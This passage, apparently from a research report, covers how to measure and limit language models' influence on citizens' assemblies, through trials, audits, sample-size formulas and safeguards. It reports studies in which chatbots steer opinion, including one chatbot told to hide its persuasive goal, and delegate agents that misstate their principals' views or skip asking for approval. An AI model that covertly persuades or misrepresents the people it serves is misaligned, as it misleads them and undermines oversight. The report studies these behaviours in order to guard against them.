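A model could sway even an assembly with carefully balanced membership. To isolate the model's effect, organisers need some groups that follow the same process without the model. Comparing members' opinions before and after the assembly is not enough, because members also hear from experts and each other.

### A trial inside an assembly

Suppose an assembly of 96 people meets in 12 groups of eight. Every member first fills in a private questionnaire. The organisers assign members to groups at random, then draw lots to choose six groups to be moderated by a language model. The other six get the same briefing, task and time, but a human moderator. Members fill in the questionnaire again before all the groups meet together, because members who worked with the model could pass its arguments on to everyone else there. If support for a proposal rises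 by 12 points in the groups with the model and by 4 points in the others, the estimated effect of the model is 8 points.

This design can detect a bias even if the model applies it equally in every group. But it compares the model with whatever replaces it, so it would miss the bias if the replacements were human moderators who shared it.

Organisers could instead give half the groups a model instructed to favour a proposal and the other half a model instructed to oppose it. If each model moves its groups by 10 points in opposite directions, the two halves end up 20 points apart, which is easier to detect. The result shows how far someone could push members by changing the model's instructions, but not whether the neutral version is biased, since any bias that both versions share cancels out. This trial deliberately steers people, as the partisan moderators at Yale did, so organisers should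 run it in a rehearsal whose vote has no effect.

Researchers have run trials that organisers could copy. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* recruited 1,465 people to get 391 complete groups of three, and asked for their opinions after the briefing, after the chatbot session and after the discussion. The study ran on Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform that Anthis and colleagues also used. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* calls for evaluation protocols that measure the quality of deliberation rather than users' satisfaction. Organisers could start with private questionnaires on opinions and knowledge.

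### How many people a trial needs

Members who have discussed an issue together tend to give more similar answers than strangers would, so eight of them provide less information than eight people interviewed separately. Statisticians call a trial that randomises whole groups a cluster randomised trial. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* explains that its sample size depends on both the number of groups and their size. The design effect, as *Sample size in cluster randomisation* defines it, is the number of people such a trial needs divided by the number it would need if it randomised individuals. With m people in each group and a within-group correlation of ρ,

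design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of eight and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so 160 people provide about as much information as 94 independent people. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization* warns that researchers who ignore the correlation become overconfident in their results.

Suppose that about half the members support a proposal and that each half of the trial has n people. The smallest shift that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

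shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.25 × 1.7 / n)

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.25 from the even split. With 320 people, n is 160 and the shift is 2.8 × 0.073 = 0.204, or about 20 percentage points.

| People | Groups of eight | Detectable shift, final answers only | Detectable shift, using first answers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 12 | 37 points | 31 points |
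| 320 | 40 | 20 points | 17 points |
| 1,344 | 168 | 10 points | 8 points |
| 5,344 | 668 | 5 points | 4 points |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between members' first and second answers. The first answers account for some of the differences between members but not for the similarity that develops during discussion, so the factor of 1.7 drops only to 1.7 − 0.7² = 1.21.

The within-group correlation of 0.1 is also an assumption. In a medical example from *Sample size in cluster randomisation*, doctors' practices with 50 patients each had a design effect of 1.17, which implies a correlation of only about 0.003. The correlation is probably higher in an assembly, where members of a group spend a weekend debating each other. If it were 0.2, the smallest shift a test with 320 people could detect would be about 24 points instead of 20. The formula also slightly understates the smallest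 detectable shift when there are few groups, and correcting for this raises the 37 points to about 41.

Shifts too small for a trial to detect can decide a vote. In Snohomish County, one vote out of 29 was worth 3.4 percentage points, less than a tenth of the smallest shift that a trial with 96 people could reliably detect. Measures such as domination and the Deliberative Reason Index have a similar problem because each group produces only one value, so 12 groups provide only 12 data points.

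### Clearing a model of influence

A trial that finds no significant effect does not show that the model had no effect. If support were exactly the same in both halves of a 96-person assembly, the 95% interval for the model's effect would still run from −26 to +26 points.

To show that a model's influence is acceptably small, organisers have to decide beforehand the largest shift they would accept, then show that the true effect is very likely to be smaller. This is called an equivalence test. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used one to show that an AI label made little difference to persuasion. The 90% interval, −2.0 to 2.1, was well inside the chosen margin of 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. The evidence that the reflection chatbot did not steer people is weaker, because it rests on finding no significant difference between the conditions.

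With groups of eight and a within-group correlation of 0.1, it would take about 5,800 people to show that a model with no effect shifts support by less than 5 points, so no single assembly can rule out moderate influence. A trial in one assembly can still detect a very large effect, and its data become more useful when pooled with data from other assemblies that run the same trial. About 14 assemblies of 96 people could together detect a 10-point shift, and about 56 could detect a 5-point shift.

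Pooling results across assemblies works only if they use comparable questionnaires and the same version of the model, which its developer may replace before all the assemblies have met. A model might also push opinion up on one subject and down on another, so that the average shift across assemblies looks harmless. Organisers could avoid some of these problems by first testing the model on the assembly's own subject with thousands of online volunteers. But volunteers in a half-hour text chat may respond differently from people who have spent three weekends together.

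### Checking a delegate against its principal

Organisers can audit a delegate without a trial by asking it questions that its principal has answered separately. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) shows why the principal's approval is not enough. Twelve people in Britain helped design agents that would answer questions about home energy use for them. They corrected the agents' descriptions of them in an interview and tried the agents out. The people and the agents then responded separately to a new set of scenarios.

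Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but they had not seen how its choices compared with their own on the new scenarios. In those scenarios, some agents always chose the same side as the person they represented, and at least one almost never did. The agents never chose "neither", although some people did. When an agent and its person took opposite sides on a proposal to slow electric-car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent was always in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents focused on managing the grid.

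Twelve people are too few to show how common such errors are. But the study shows that someone who compares many delegates can notice a shared bias that no principal could see from her own delegate alone.

An assembly's organisers could hold back ten questions from the interview. Principals should answer them before seeing the delegate's answers, because some of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. Ten questions are too few to measure one delegate's accuracy well, since eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. But a hundred delegates would provide 1,000 comparisons, which should be enough to detect a sizeable lean that the delegates share.

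The auditor also needs two benchmarks. One is a model given no information about the person, which Peng and colleagues found to be nearly as accurate as a detailed digital twin. The other is the person's consistency, which the auditor can measure by repeating some questions a week or two later.

### Reruns, logs and missing views

An auditor can also repeat part of a session with a different model. This is easiest for drafting, because the second model can work from the same written opinions. Each model should write several drafts. If drafts from different models differ more than drafts from the same model, the choice of model affected the text.

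A discussion is much harder to rerun, because members cannot forget the first one, and simulated members are poor substitutes. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about turning over cards, using agents that each started from one participant's initial answer. Of the 45 human groups where everyone had spoken, 51% ended in complete agreement, compared with 85% when agents replayed those discussions and 96% when the model used extended reasoning. Shao then disguised the puzzle so that the model could not recall the well-known answer. The reasoning agents still almost always agreed, but 74% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

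A simulated rerun could therefore make a consensus look inevitable when real members might have stayed divided. Auditors could first test the simulation on past discussions with known results. Similarly, in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), starting with scenarios they could verify helped emergency planners come to trust the simulations.

Published logs would show what the model did in the real session. A complete log would include the interviews and notes, the model's version and instructions, and every message, draft and ranking. It cannot show what members would have decided without the model. It may also expose private information. Some of Fell's participants told their agents about health problems or past homelessness, and Fell shared none of the data, even privately. Organisers could publish the instructions and drafts but let only an independent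 auditor see the personal material.

An auditor can check whether a summary leaves views out by comparing it with each member's opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used this method and found that summaries covered minority opinions less well. The study's specially trained scoring model takes about 0.03 seconds per opinion, so it could help with thousands of comments. In an assembly of 29, the organisers can instead ask each member whether the summary includes her view and her reason for it.

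Gudiño-Rosero measures omissions by groups of views instead of by individuals, sorting opinions into clusters and counting how many clusters a text covers. In a test on 12 Swiss popular votes, statements written by a model generally covered more of the viewpoints within a party than the party's own press releases did. Those viewpoints came from agents that represented lawmakers, so views that the agents missed could not count as omissions. An auditor of an assembly should form the clusters from what members wrote before the discussion.

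### Preconditions for simulated participants

Simulations need stricter rules when they contribute to a decision. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions. The paper is about simulated populations, but the conditions also suit invented participants such as the business owner in the student assembly.

The first condition is that policymakers should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. Past records may reflect discrimination, so developers should also check the simulation against the group's own accounts and state what it cannot capture. The second condition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Its members should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before developers build the simulation, because commenting on finished results gives them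 much less control.

The third condition is accountability. The official record should name whoever made each important choice. The body that commissioned the simulation should not control its validation, and affected people need a formal way to challenge the simulation. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish and update a report on how they built and validated the simulation, who should interpret it, and where it has succeeded or failed.

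If Snohomish County had used a simulated 911 operator, Luo and colleagues' conditions would have required real operators to help design and test it, and allowed them to dispute what it told the assembly. But an organiser who can find operators willing to do this could invite them to speak instead. The conditions are more practical for a simulation that many assemblies will reuse. Luo and colleagues argue for the conditions but did not test whether they prevent harm.

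### Limits on what a model may do

Organisers can also limit a model's influence without knowing how large it is.

| Limit | Route of influence it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the model's instructions | Persuasion by a speaker that seems neutral | Members may also discount good arguments |
| Capping words, turns or the number of models | Outtalking members or flooding them with claims | Members hear less information |
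| Making the model speak last | Framing the issue before members have spoken | The model gets the last word |
| Giving the model no vote | Delegates' errors deciding a close result | Absent people have less say |
| Using several model families | One model's bias affecting everyone | More models to test, and unequal advocates |
| Having people write the drafts | Choosing the wording and which objections survive | Time, and the human drafter's own bias |
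| Interviewing principals on the topic | Filling gaps with the model's default view | Principals' time, and leading questions |
| Requiring approval before submission | Misstating a principal's view | Busy people may not reply |
| Allowing principals to withdraw | Errors they discover later | Results may change after the discussion |

**Disclosure** has the strongest evidence for limiting a model's influence, provided that it covers the model's purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, and 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions. The label alone probably failed because at least 98% of people in every condition already knew they were talking to an AI. Labels on written messages did no better in *Labeling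 Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), although nearly everyone believed the labels.

The instructions that people saw included an order to hide the chatbot's goal, which may explain part of the drop. A delegate without such an order might lose less influence. The notice's effect could also fade over several weekends as members get used to it.

Caps on speech length should help. Models were less persuasive when limited to human debaters' length and pace, and wordier delegates had more influence in simulations by Anthis and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a fixed number of turns to use at any time, but have not tested this. The proportion of models also matters. In the shared-wording experiment of *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people led the consensus when one in eight participants was a model, but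 when one in three was, the models supplied 61% of the final words. The tipping point might be different in a policy debate.

**Having the model speak last** gives members time to form their own views first, but it may also increase the model's influence. Delegates that spoke later had more influence in Anthis and colleagues' simulations, possibly because a model revised the group's policy after each round and the latest arguments were the easiest to include. Human listeners might respond differently. Until someone tests this, a random speaking order seems safer, with members writing down their own views before anyone speaks.

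Withholding the vote prevents a delegate from casting a mistaken one, but the delegate can still persuade others, as models without a vote did in the persuasion experiments. Neither Habermolt nor Anthis and colleagues compared delegates that could vote with delegates that could not, so the effect of withholding the vote on the rest of the discussion is unknown.

**Using several model families** gives less protection against shared errors than the number of families suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one dataset. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

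Shared errors can make a majority vote worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, including about 14% where the majority answer was wrong.

Organisers would do better to choose models that answer test questions differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared sets of models selected for measured diversity with equally capable sets. The diverse sets gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the difference was at most 4.3 per 100 questions. The benchmark questions had correct answers, so the results do not show whether the method would diversify the models' values. Using different models also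 gives some principals a more influential advocate than others have. Assigning the models at random would give everyone the same chance of getting a more influential one.

**Human drafting** removes the model's influence over the wording, but members may like the result less. When the Habermas Machine was compared with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's drafts. That comparison measured approval, so it does not show whose drafts distort a group's view more. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* emphasises the machine's speed and capacity for large groups over any superhuman skill, and these advantages matter less in an assembly of 29. People could write the draft there and use a model only to look for missing objections.

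**Topic-specific interviews** have some indirect support, because Low and colleagues found more varied opinions after them. Some of the worst mismatches in Fell's study concerned electric cars, which the interviews had not covered. But more detail can mislead an agent. One participant opposed special energy tariffs for poorer households, and Fell updated the agent to reflect this. The agent then opposed a later proposal involving such tariffs, but the participant was neutral on it.

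The software should always require **approval before submission**, because models are unreliable at deciding when to ask for it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. Every model asked its user less often when it had to carry out a task than when it only judged whether a proposed action was acceptable, but the same models followed explicit rules almost perfectly. Optional review seems too weak, given how few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion. Compulsory approval would catch obvious mistakes, but Fell's results suggest that people may also approve a fluent statement that is not quite their view. Asking principals for their own answer before showing them the delegate's would make this less likely.

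**A right to withdraw** matches what most of Fell's participants said they wanted. They would give general consent to uses of their agent if they were told about each one and could opt out. Habermolt already lets users withdraw an opinion and recalculates the result, but no experiment there measured how well this limits the harm. Withdrawal can remove a delegate's vote or ranking, but members will already have heard its arguments. Withdrawal also needs a deadline, because a government cannot act on a recommendation that might lose its majority the following month.
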